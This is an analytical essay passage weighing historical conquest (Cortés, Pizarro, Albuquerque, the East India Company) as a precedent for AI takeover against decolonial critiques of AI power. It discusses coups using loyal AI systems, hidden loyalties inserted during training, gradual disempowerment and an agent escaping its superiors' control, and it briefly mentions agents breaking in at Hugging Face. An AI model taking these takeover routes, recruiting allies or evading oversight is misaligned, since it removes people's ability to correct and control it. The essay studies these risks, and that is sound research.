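Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made the comparison in detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* while working at AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of AI. He was answering a simple picture of takeover that he described in a talk that June, and in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he calls the conquistadors counterexamples to it. In this picture, an AI system starts in a laboratory with very little money and can win only if it is stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take god-like intelligence or technology.

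His main case is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Cortés marched to Tenochtitlan, an island capital of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the city's people rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, gathered more allies and came back. The table below gives Kokotajlo's ranges for the final assault in 1521, and its last three rows are derived from those ranges.

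| | Low figures | High figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish troops | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Indigenous allies of the Spanish | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Aztec warriors | 80,000 | 300,000 |
| Spanish share of the attacking army | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Aztec warriors per Spaniard | 80 | 300 |
| Aztec warriors per attacker of any kind | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Nobody knows which side was larger. Depending on the estimates used, there were between 0.4 and 3.7 Aztec warriors per attacker. By 1521 Cortés was fighting alongside a huge army, so the battle isn't evidence that a tiny army can beat a huge one, but it does show that a conqueror can begin with 500 men and gain the rest of his army along the way. That is enough to support Kokotajlo's point about how much power an AI would need at the start.

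He describes his other cases more briefly. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, ambushed him, gave the empire orders through him, and then killed him. The Spaniards went on to rule through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a chain of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

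Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, knows little about its targets, has only a modest lead in technology and cunning, and is divided against itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had the advantage of experience, because they had dealt with many unfamiliar peoples, while the people they attacked had never met anyone like them. He calls this a non-expert guess.

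He also explains that by calling these men "successful" he means only that they achieved their goals, "not that what they achieved was good", and he states plainly in his summary that they enslaved the people they conquered. It would be unfair to accuse him of admiring them, but he tells each story mainly through the invaders' decisions, and that affects what he learns from it.

The three cases were chosen because they succeeded, so their success might also be a matter of luck. Kokotajlo notes that he had never heard of Afonso until he predicted that a third case must exist and went looking for one. When a listener asked about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. By that guess, if only the two conquests of empires count as successes, between one in seven and one in four expeditions succeeded. He could reply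 that the starving parties never found an empire to attack, and that the two largest American empires both fell to the first Spaniards who tried to conquer them.

### Disease

Some readers objected that disease had decided the outcome in the Americas. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a large part of a population that had no immunity to them, so the Spaniards may have defeated societies that were already collapsing. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He reasoned that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90%, a force that beat an empire 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. But strength may fall much faster than population, because an epidemic also kills commanders and officials, and the survivors may not know whom to obey.

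The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala, entered the capital and seized the emperor before smallpox spread, so disease cannot explain how he got that far. But the inhabitants then drove him out, and he captured the city only after the epidemic. Kokotajlo's best evidence against the objection is that Afonso had no epidemic to help him, but Afonso took ports and did not conquer the empires behind them. Both conquests of whole empires happened during or soon after an epidemic, so the three cases cannot show that a small force could have conquered an empire without one.

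### The allies

Historians have corrected the story that a few hundred Spaniards toppled an empire. In the best-known correction, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall denies that Indigenous people took the conquistadors for gods or that a handful of Spaniards brought down great empires very quickly. Publishers Weekly's review summarises his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". A less favourable review, Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complains that earlier historians had already debunked most of these myths, especially around the 500th anniversary of Columbus's voyage. If so, the correction was standard scholarship long before anyone used the conquest as a model of AI takeover.

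The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), explains why the Tlaxcaltecs joined the Spaniards. They fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then supplied them with food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of warriors. Based on their own experience of empire, they thought they were choosing between the Aztecs and another power of a familiar kind. A Mesoamerican power usually took tribute from the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, but Spain was beginning to rule its conquests directly. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* adds that many people joined to survive and to end the constant warfare of Aztec rule, and that the Spaniards later wrote these allies out of the story.

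This is a better explanation than Kokotajlo's remark that the locals often badly misjudged the conquistadors. Their mistake came from reasoning sensibly from every empire they had known. People who bargain with an AI system could make the same mistake by assuming it wants what a powerful company or government would want.

Kokotajlo acknowledges the role of local allies. His post describes local support as crucial to Afonso, and in the discussion after his talk he said that Indigenous allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. In the talk he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. Restall's point about speed is harder for him to answer. Kokotajlo writes of conquests "in the span of a few years", yet by his own account Spain took forty years, until 1572, to complete its control of the Inca lands.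 Another participant in the discussion said that the last Indigenous rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

Kokotajlo answers that a people has already lost once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst happens a century later. This definition of takeover is reasonable but hard to apply at the time. In 1530 an Inca could not have known that the chance was about to disappear, and historians who know the outcome still disagree about when it did.

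### Guns as a comparison

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also use the Aztecs in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but for a different purpose. Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", argues that a superintelligence would attack with technology that people had not known was possible. They write that this would be "like the Aztecs facing down guns", in a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* One reviewer, excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), lists Aztec warriors who know nothing of guns among the characters in the book's parables.

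Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs to show what an unforeseeable weapon would be like, whereas Kokotajlo uses them to show that a conqueror doesn't need one. He says that the Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, the soldiers fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs had also known about guns for months when they drove the Spaniards out of the capital in 1520.

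The line about guns is therefore a poor account of why Tenochtitlan fell. It still illustrates the argument about unforeseen technology, since nobody in Mexico in 1500 could have predicted a cannon and the argument doesn't depend on the Aztecs having lost because of one, but it adds no evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replying to people who say that their work will destroy the world, object that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. Matthew Barnett was one of the readers who had pressed Kokotajlo about disease five years earlier.

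Kokotajlo's version of takeover avoids Torres's complaint about far-fetched mechanisms, because people have done every step in it. His cases are evidence that a small group can take lasting control, but they hardly bear on extinction. The Spaniards wanted labour, tribute and converts, so they had reasons to keep the conquered alive, and millions of people in Mexico and Peru descend from the survivors.

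### Whether the fear is a projection

Safety writers who model AI takeover on colonial conquest may be describing the conquerors more than AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, makes a similar argument about corporations. It begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that has the harmless job of picking strawberries, keeps improving itself, and ends by covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang recognises in this the behaviour of a technology company that grows at any cost and destroys its competitors. Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017) quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thinks we should worry more about the companies than the machines.

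A decolonial version of Chiang's argument would replace the company with the coloniser. People whose societies took land from anyone too weak to defend it might expect a stronger being to treat them the same way. Ali comes close to this argument, though the people he describes fear losing their rank more than being treated as they have treated others. Pechawis instead fears that AI really will act on its makers' values. If he is right, its makers have good reason to fear it, whereas a powerful AI might be harmless if they only imagine that it resembles them.

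Even if the takeover scenario were pure projection, that would not refute premise 5, since a belief's origin does not make it false. Premise 5 is about what misaligned systems could do. Kokotajlo likewise offers his cases as evidence that a small force can win, not that an AI would want to fight.

Projection matters more for motives. Chiang's objection would be strong if human conquest were the only reason to expect machines to seek power, since a machine has no king to please or family to enrich. But Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence does not rely on such motives, because his pi-calculating machine would acquire computers only as a means of calculating pi. To refute this argument, a critic has to show that more resources would not help the machine, or that it would not seek them even if they would.

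Strong powers have not always conquered weaker ones. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors of China sent fleets across the Indian Ocean that were much bigger than any Afonso commanded. The fleets sometimes used force, but China founded no overseas empire and then stopped the voyages. This supports the decolonial reading that conquest came from particular institutions and beliefs, not from strength as such. But China's restraint did not protect the people of the ports when the Portuguese arrived with different aims. A safety writer could similarly argue that in a world with many AI systems, the good behavior of most would not protect people from one with different aims.

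Chiang's comparison can also strengthen the case he is criticising. If companies pursue growth in ways that many of their own employees would reject, then organisations of people with consciences can act as though they had none, which is some evidence for the difficulty described in premise 4. Chiang also made a separate argument about the technology in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) lists as *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to its subtitle, "the singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, will probably never come. This challenges a premise of any version of the argument that depends on runaway self-improvement, as Musk's strawberry example does, but Carlsmith's version does not assume it.

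### Borrowed armies and broken treaties

Kokotajlo and the historians agree on much of how these conquests worked. The invaders gave people who resented their rulers a reason to change sides. They seized or replaced the ruler and issued orders through offices that people already obeyed. In Mexico they kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and worked through local nobles because few Spaniards spoke the languages. Kokotajlo records that they later broke their treaties with their allies. Decolonial critics reject rankings of peoples by intelligence, so they have good reason to point out that none of this required the Spaniards to be more intelligent than the people they defeated.

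The East India Company, a British trading firm, took Bengal in a similar way. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, the company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal after one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to betray him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the province's taxes. A business with a modest army thus came to govern tens of millions of people, largely through deals and an existing tax system. The company was an example of both Chiang's corporation and the decolonial critics' coloniser.

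Kokotajlo draws a lesson for AI that a decolonial critic could accept. He imagines humans with AI advisers fighting humans without them, rather than humans fighting robots. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using people who obey them to suppress those who don't. If takeover worked like that, existing injustice would make humanity more vulnerable to it. The peoples who paid tribute to Tenochtitlan had good reasons to want its fall, and Cortés offered them a chance to bring it about. A country or a group of workers that gets nothing from the present order might likewise accept help from an AI system, or from a faction that relied on one, without being foolish or treacherous. Making that order fairer would then reduce the risk of takeover as well as serve justice.

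But centralised authority can also leave a society vulnerable. The Aztec and Inca empires were easier for the Spanish to take partly because so much authority ran through one man. The Maya lived in many separate states with no single emperor to kidnap, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697. Both grievances and centralisation helped the invaders, so we can't draw a simple lesson from this history about whether people should face AI under one authority or many.

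The allies' later fate can also be read in opposite ways. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* claims that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and infers that an AI might keep its promises to humans to protect its reputation. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, but they had to keep bargaining for it, partly by sending Spain a history that showed them as loyal from the start. That history shows local people bringing Cortés turkeys at the first meeting, but a map painted by the Tlaxcaltecs' Otomi neighbours shows conquistadors on horseback beheading people in the same area.

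The same post suggests that people who adapted to Cortés's Catholicism fared better, so adapting to an AI's values might be wise. A decolonial critic would recognise this as the advice that missionaries gave. Following it may have been prudent for people with no other choice, but it is advice for living after a defeat, and those who followed it often gave up the religion and customs they had wanted to save. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* illustrates that loss with the colonisation of Australia, where settlers treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible, as a superintelligence might treat human ones.

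Cortés also resembles a misaligned agent in a way that Kokotajlo only touches on. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. He was out of his superiors' control, yet he brought Spain the land and gold it wanted. A safety writer would be interested in the fact that nobody could stop him. A decolonial critic would answer that an obedient Cortés would have been no better for the Aztecs. Both are right, and the example shows why solving the problem in premise 4 would protect the people who give a system its orders more reliably than anyone else.

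### What conquest cannot show about software

*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares the Aztec emperor's problem of how to treat the strangers with humanity's problem of how to treat AI, but acknowledges "many important disanalogies". The largest is that the conquistadors and the conquered were equally intelligent. The historical cases can therefore show that a takeover is possible without superior intelligence, but not how much superior intelligence would add or whether it would make allies unnecessary.

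Pizarro also could not turn 168 soldiers into 168,000, whereas anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a program. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* bases a separate case for premise 5 on this difference. It argues that even AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they rivaled it in numbers and resources. This argument doesn't depend on the history of conquest, so errors in Kokotajlo's account of Mexico would not weaken it. It does need an explanation of how misaligned systems would obtain so many computers and why people would keep supplying them with power.

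Machines also have different vulnerabilities from the Spaniards. An epidemic would weaken people but not software. Cortés's men could live off the land and their allies' maize, while software depends on chip factories, cooling and electricity that people still run. An AI system that had replaced those workers would no longer need human labor, which was usually the reason conquerors kept a defeated population alive.

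Finally, the Aztecs could not train Cortés, read his thoughts or keep him in a test environment. Developers can do something like all of these with AI systems, though imperfectly, as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face showed. People quarantined the main model after that incident, but the Aztec emperor had no such remedy once the Spaniards were inside his palace. We can't learn from the conquests of Mexico and Peru how long such remedies would keep working against more capable systems.

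## Concentration of power: what the two sides share and where they part

In the safety text *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also compare a country to the conquistadors. They write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spaniards were to the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. In their comparison, the AI does what its owners want.

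Some safety writers now worry about concentration of power as much as misalignment. Power is concentrated in this sense when a small group, company or state gains control that others cannot contest. Carlsmith left such events out of his argument because he counted only losses of power to machines. Decolonial critics say that a few companies and countries already have too much of that control.

### Coups without accomplices

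Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In their 2025 work on "AI-enabled coups", Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. A leader who replaced soldiers, officials and engineers with AI systems would no longer need their consent.

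Suppose a coup requires the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance is about 90%. Real conspirators watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and the first figure is too low, but a smaller circle still helps the plotters.

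Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to such a coup:

- The head of a company or government could staff it with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Someone with access to the training process could hide a loyalty in systems that other people then rely on, such as an army's.
- A few people could have sole use of the systems that are best at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

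The first two routes need AI that reliably does what somebody wants, so progress on the problem in premise 4 could make a coup easier. But the older worry about misalignment would remain, because a leader who took power this way would have to trust AI systems with weapons and policing, and would have few people left to watch them. Misaligned systems would then be well placed to take control.

Decolonial critics could fairly ask whom soldiers' ability to refuse orders has protected. In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers turned against it, and the British needed more than a year to defeat the rebellion. But at Amritsar in 1919, about fifty soldiers of the British Indian Army obeyed an order to fire on an unarmed crowd and killed at least 379 people. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when they see the victims as their own people, and empires often recruited one people to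 police another. The possibility of refusal gave colonised peoples some protection, though it was weak, and AI soldiers would remove it.

### Losing power without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including ARCHES co-author David Krueger, describe a loss of power that nobody has to plan. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, but mostly because they are needed. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

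If AI systems can do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't, and countries that keep people in charge of defence and planning will fall behind their rivals. Each decision to replace people may look sensible to the person making it, and each AI system may do exactly what its user asks. People may still end up unable to change anything important. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment if people live comfortably, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer secure basic necessities.

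They support the part about states with the example of countries that live off oil, whose governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. To see why, suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 from people's work and spending, and half the country stops work in protest. The government loses $40. If it raises only $10 from people and the rest from AI companies, the same protest costs it $5.

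Kulveit and colleagues favour taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but warn that this would shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also propose ways to measure human influence, rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

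*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires small gains to continue until machines can replace people in almost every role, though it does not depend on a sudden leap. If progress stopped earlier, people would keep some leverage through the remaining work, although those who had lost their jobs would have little of that leverage.

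### An order that already exists

Decolonial accounts of power in AI do not depend on such a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) applies Quijano's account of coloniality to AI, focusing mainly on the economy and knowledge.

The decolonial critics' economic argument covers AI production from mining to the finished product. Africa supplies 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, and mining has polluted water in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Highly paid software jobs are mostly in wealthy Western countries, while ghost workers label much of the data for piece rates. Apart from the United States, the countries with the most ghost workers are India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines.

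All five are former colonies. Colonial rulers brought English to four of them, and much of this work requires English, so colonial rule plausibly contributed to the present division of labour. The United States also has many such workers, so there must be other causes too.

In their best-known example, OpenAI hired Kenyan workers through Sama, a San Francisco firm, to help make ChatGPT less harmful. The workers spent nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and some said the work had scarred them mentally. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, though the comparison is rough if that minimum is a pre-tax figure. Still, they were doing safety work in the everyday sense, and the company was not measuring their own safety.

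Muldoon and Wu also object to the claim that AI is universal. They argue that European science presented local ways of classifying the world as valid everywhere, and that AI companies do the same when they call their systems general or neutral. ImageNet, a collection of pictures that researchers worldwide have used to train and test software, took 45% of its images from the United States. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, together supplied about 2%. These figures show that a supposedly general dataset was mostly Western. They are weaker evidence that the statistical methods are Western, because the same methods would work on a more balanced collection.

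Like Mohamed and colleagues, Muldoon and Wu warn against a simple division between the West and the rest. They find China hard to place because European powers exploited it and it now seeks influence in Africa and leadership in AI. They leave to later research how decolonial theory should deal with a strong country that was once a target of empire. The answer matters for any proposal about who should control AI, because taking power away from American companies could hand it to Chinese ones.

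The journalist Karen Hao reached similar conclusions through reporting. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (Hao, 2022) introduced a series on "AI colonialism" in *MIT Technology Review*. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which is mainly about OpenAI, compares AI companies with empires. Hao argues that the companies claim resources that belong to others, such as writers' and artists' work, and profit from badly paid labour. In her account, they also employ so many researchers that they shape what the public knows about AI, and they present their expansion as a mission for humanity that they must complete before a worse rival does. She acknowledges that they do not use the open violence of the old empires.

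OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not trust Google to develop AGI safely, so a belief that AGI could be disastrous helped to produce another company trying to build it. People who warn of catastrophe should therefore consider what their listeners will do with the warning, since an ambitious person may conclude that AGI is too dangerous to leave to rivals.

### The same mechanisms and different baselines

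Both sides describe institutions that escape the control of the people they affect, and both think ownership of chips, data and models makes this easier. Davidson and his co-authors fear that somebody will overthrow constitutional government, so they want to protect the present order. Muldoon and Wu see the present order itself as the harm. Preventing every coup would not improve the Kenyan workers' situation, nor would paying those workers properly prevent a coup.

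Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, and say in a footnote that they take no position on whether those institutions are just. Their example of an economy that serves people is that consumers in rich areas can reliably buy coffee, though they acknowledge in another footnote that the coffee trade has problems. Coffee spread around the world largely through colonial plantations, many of them worked by enslaved people, and the people who pick it today may disagree with those who drink it about how well the system serves human wishes.

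Colonial history also tests their claim that being needed gives people influence. In the eighteenth century, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue grew much of the coffee that Europeans drank. Their owners depended on them, yet treated them with extreme cruelty and gave them neither votes nor wages. The enslaved people won their freedom through a revolt that began in 1791 and ended in Haiti's independence, after a war that killed a large part of the population. Muldoon and Wu also cite Quijano's point that colonisers in Latin America treated forced labourers as expendable.

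Colonized people often fared worse, though, when colonists did not need their labor. In much of Australia and North America, colonists wanted the land and brought in other workers, so they had little reason to let the inhabitants stay and drove them off. This history supports a weaker version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Dependence on people limits how far the powerful can go and gives those they exploit something to withhold, even though it does not make institutions serve them.

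Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as places where the need for educated workers helped turn autocracies into democracies, and Muldoon and Wu list them among the countries that refine and assemble electronic components. Both were Japanese colonies until 1945, and they grew rich partly because companies needed their workers' skills. A poorer country could not follow them if machines had taken that work. The researchers Muldoon and Wu cite expect lasting demand for data labelling because industry keeps setting AI harder tasks. If they are right, the question for Kenyan workers is how to get better pay, but if that demand ends, those workers will lose their pay and the power to strike for more.

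Kulveit and colleagues discuss colonised peoples once, to illustrate relative disempowerment. They point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and have stronger links with one another than before, yet remain marginal within modern states. The example fits the outcome they fear better than the way they think it will happen. Indigenous nations lost their power through war, forced removal and broken treaties, and many settlers intended that loss. Incentives can leave people powerless without anyone intending it, but a society that watched only for this would miss deliberate dispossession, which decolonial critics know best.

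The proposed measurements have a related gap, because they don't track which people and countries hold influence. Kulveit and colleagues would track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and what share of the economy belongs to AI. An economy in which five billionaires made every important decision would score well on the first measure, because humans would be in charge. The researchers also suggest tracking how wealth is divided, but only between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. Adding measures of who holds influence would take little extra work and would be useful to both sides.

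Some safeguards could also serve both sides. People who label data or judge a model's answers see some of the material that shapes it, so they might notice if someone were training it to favour one politician. Muldoon and Wu report that the platforms keep these workers anonymous and give them few ways to communicate with clients. Giving them a right to speak up and protection against dismissal would improve their position and add people who could expose a plot. A company's own engineers could still add a secret loyalty without showing the data to anyone outside.

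### Which claims fit together

The table pairs claims from the two sides. The claims in a pair can be consistent even if the people who make them dislike each other's reasons.

| Decolonial claim | Safety claim | Do they fit together? |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms hold too much unaccountable power (Muldoon and Wu, Hao) | AI staff could free leaders from human checks (Davidson and co-authors) | Yes |
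| The present order exploits poorer countries (Muldoon and Wu) | Present institutions serve people fairly well (Kulveit and colleagues) | Only if they serve some people much better than others |
| AI will act on its makers' harmful values (Pechawis) | Misaligned AI could take over (Carlsmith) | Yes, as risks, though Pechawis is not worried about the second |
| Researchers should stop trying to build AGI (Gebru and Torres) | The world should pause AI research (Yudkowsky) | Mostly |
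| Powerful states block limits on their own weapons (Ali) | A pause would fail without verification and the threat of force (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes |
| Communities should be able to hold and change models (Varshney) | States should keep dangerous models from rogue actors (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not for the most dangerous models |
| Western dominance of AI should end (Muldoon and Wu) | The West should stay at the forefront (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No |

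The two sides agree about a pause, but a pause would let the companies and countries with the strongest models keep their lead for as long as it lasted. Gebru and Torres think nobody should be building AGI, so they could accept this more easily than a government that wants its own AI industry. Such a government could still support a pause if the pause also limited how the leading companies and countries used their existing models.

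Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary pause to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Ali's example of the attempt to ban autonomous weapons supports the same conclusion. The national security strategists and the decolonial critic thus agree that powerful states will not restrain themselves out of goodwill. The strategists conclude that rivals must restrain each other by threats, whereas Ali concludes that people should resist the whole project.

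### Who should have powerful models

The hardest conflict is over access. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips and stop their smuggling. They want companies to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also want AI systems to screen out dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens. They argue that an expert AI system could help a small group make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and that attackers have the advantage over defenders in both cases.

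People in poorer countries have at least as much reason as anyone else to fear an engineered virus, which would cross borders and do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, only about one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated. This also supports the critics, because countries that rely on others for a vital technology often get it late. Wide access to powerful AI might help these countries make their own vaccines, but it might also help somebody make the next virus.

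How far the two demands clash depends on what "access" means. A hospital in Nairobi may want to use a company's model over the internet, keep a copy it can change, or own the chips that run it. It may also want its government to have a say in the rules. Concern about bioweapons is no reason to forbid use over the internet, and a model that answers health questions in Kiswahili, like the one Varshney describes, doesn't need to be able to design viruses. If dangerous skills could be kept out of open models, most of what Varshney wants would be compatible with most of what Hendrycks and colleagues want.

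A serious conflict remains. A model's general skill at biology may be hard to separate from its dangerous skills. A ministry that uses a foreign company's service also depends on that company and its government, either of which could cut it off. And if the strongest models stay closed, communities that insist on holding their own copies will always have weaker ones. They might reasonably accept this to prevent a pandemic, but they would want a say in deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

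Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", and say that stopping smuggling keeps decisions with "more responsible states". They therefore treat a large state that behaves badly as a rival to deter, but a small one as a rogue that should be denied chips. This is partly practical, since it is easier to keep chips from a small country. But it means the label depends partly on a state's size, and the scheme gives nobody the job of judging whether the large states behave responsibly.

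Their plan restrains the large states in one way. They oppose an American project to monopolise superintelligence because China would not wait to see the result. They expect any state that bids for dominance to face sabotage of its data centres, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. But only states with good enough spies, hackers or missiles can take part. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if one state lost control of its AI, all states would be in danger, yet Kenya or Bolivia could only hope that a great power stopped it in time.

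They also recommend placing data centres far from large populations, so that an attack on them would spare cities. Nuclear powers chose test sites by the same reasoning, but the places they regarded as remote were inhabited. Britain tested bombs on Aboriginal land at Maralinga in Australia, France in the Algerian Sahara and Polynesia, and the United States in the Marshall Islands. A sabotaged data centre would release no fallout, so the danger is much smaller, but the people nearby should have a say before they become part of someone else's deterrent.

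Nuclear history also offers a better model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons for the time being, and India has always refused to sign it because it divides countries into those allowed to have the bomb and those not. A year earlier, Latin American governments had negotiated the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from their region, and African governments agreed to a similar treaty in 1996. These states chose to give up a dangerous technology, and also asked the nuclear powers to promise not to use the weapons against them. Similar regional agreements on AI could combine strict limits with self-determination, although software is much easier to copy and hide than a bomb.

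Tight control also conflicts with another safety concern. Sole access to the strongest systems is one of the three routes to a coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe, so a safety writer who fears coups cannot simply want as few holders as possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single holder has a 12% chance of using a model to dominate everyone else, and that this risk shrinks in proportion as more parties hold it. Suppose also that each holder adds a 0.5% risk that terrorists will steal the model. A simple sum gives:

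| Number of holders | Risk of domination | Risk of theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 10% | 10.6% |

On these figures, about five holders would be best, though other figures would give another number, and holders might collude or fight. Even a perfect estimate of the number would not settle who the holders should be. A plan with all five in California could have the same total risk as a plan with one on each of five continents. Safety arguments leave that choice open, and decolonial arguments about who has had to live under other people's decisions can help to make it.

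### Letters and statements

The two sides have had chances to act together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru had co-written with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days in a statement on DAIR's website.

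They welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling AI-generated material, but accused it of spreading fear and hype about imaginary digital minds while ignoring the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted regulation that made companies disclose what they had built and how, and held them responsible for the results. No major laboratory paused its work as the letter had asked.

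The reply described the letter's emphasis fairly, and its complaint about power would fit easily into the later work by Davidson and Kulveit. But it gave little argument for calling powerful AI minds imaginary, the claim that mattered most to the other side. Its demand for disclosure would also have helped anyone worried about takeover, since regulators cannot check a system for dangerous skills if they do not know it exists.

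In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement mentioned disempowerment and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

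A ban on superintelligence would leave today's open models alone, so Varshney could support it without giving up his proposal for community-held models. The condition about public support also partly addresses the critics' concerns, because even a perfectly safe system would need people's agreement. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. If a majority of Americans approved, the roughly 96% of the world's population who aren't American would still have to live with the result.
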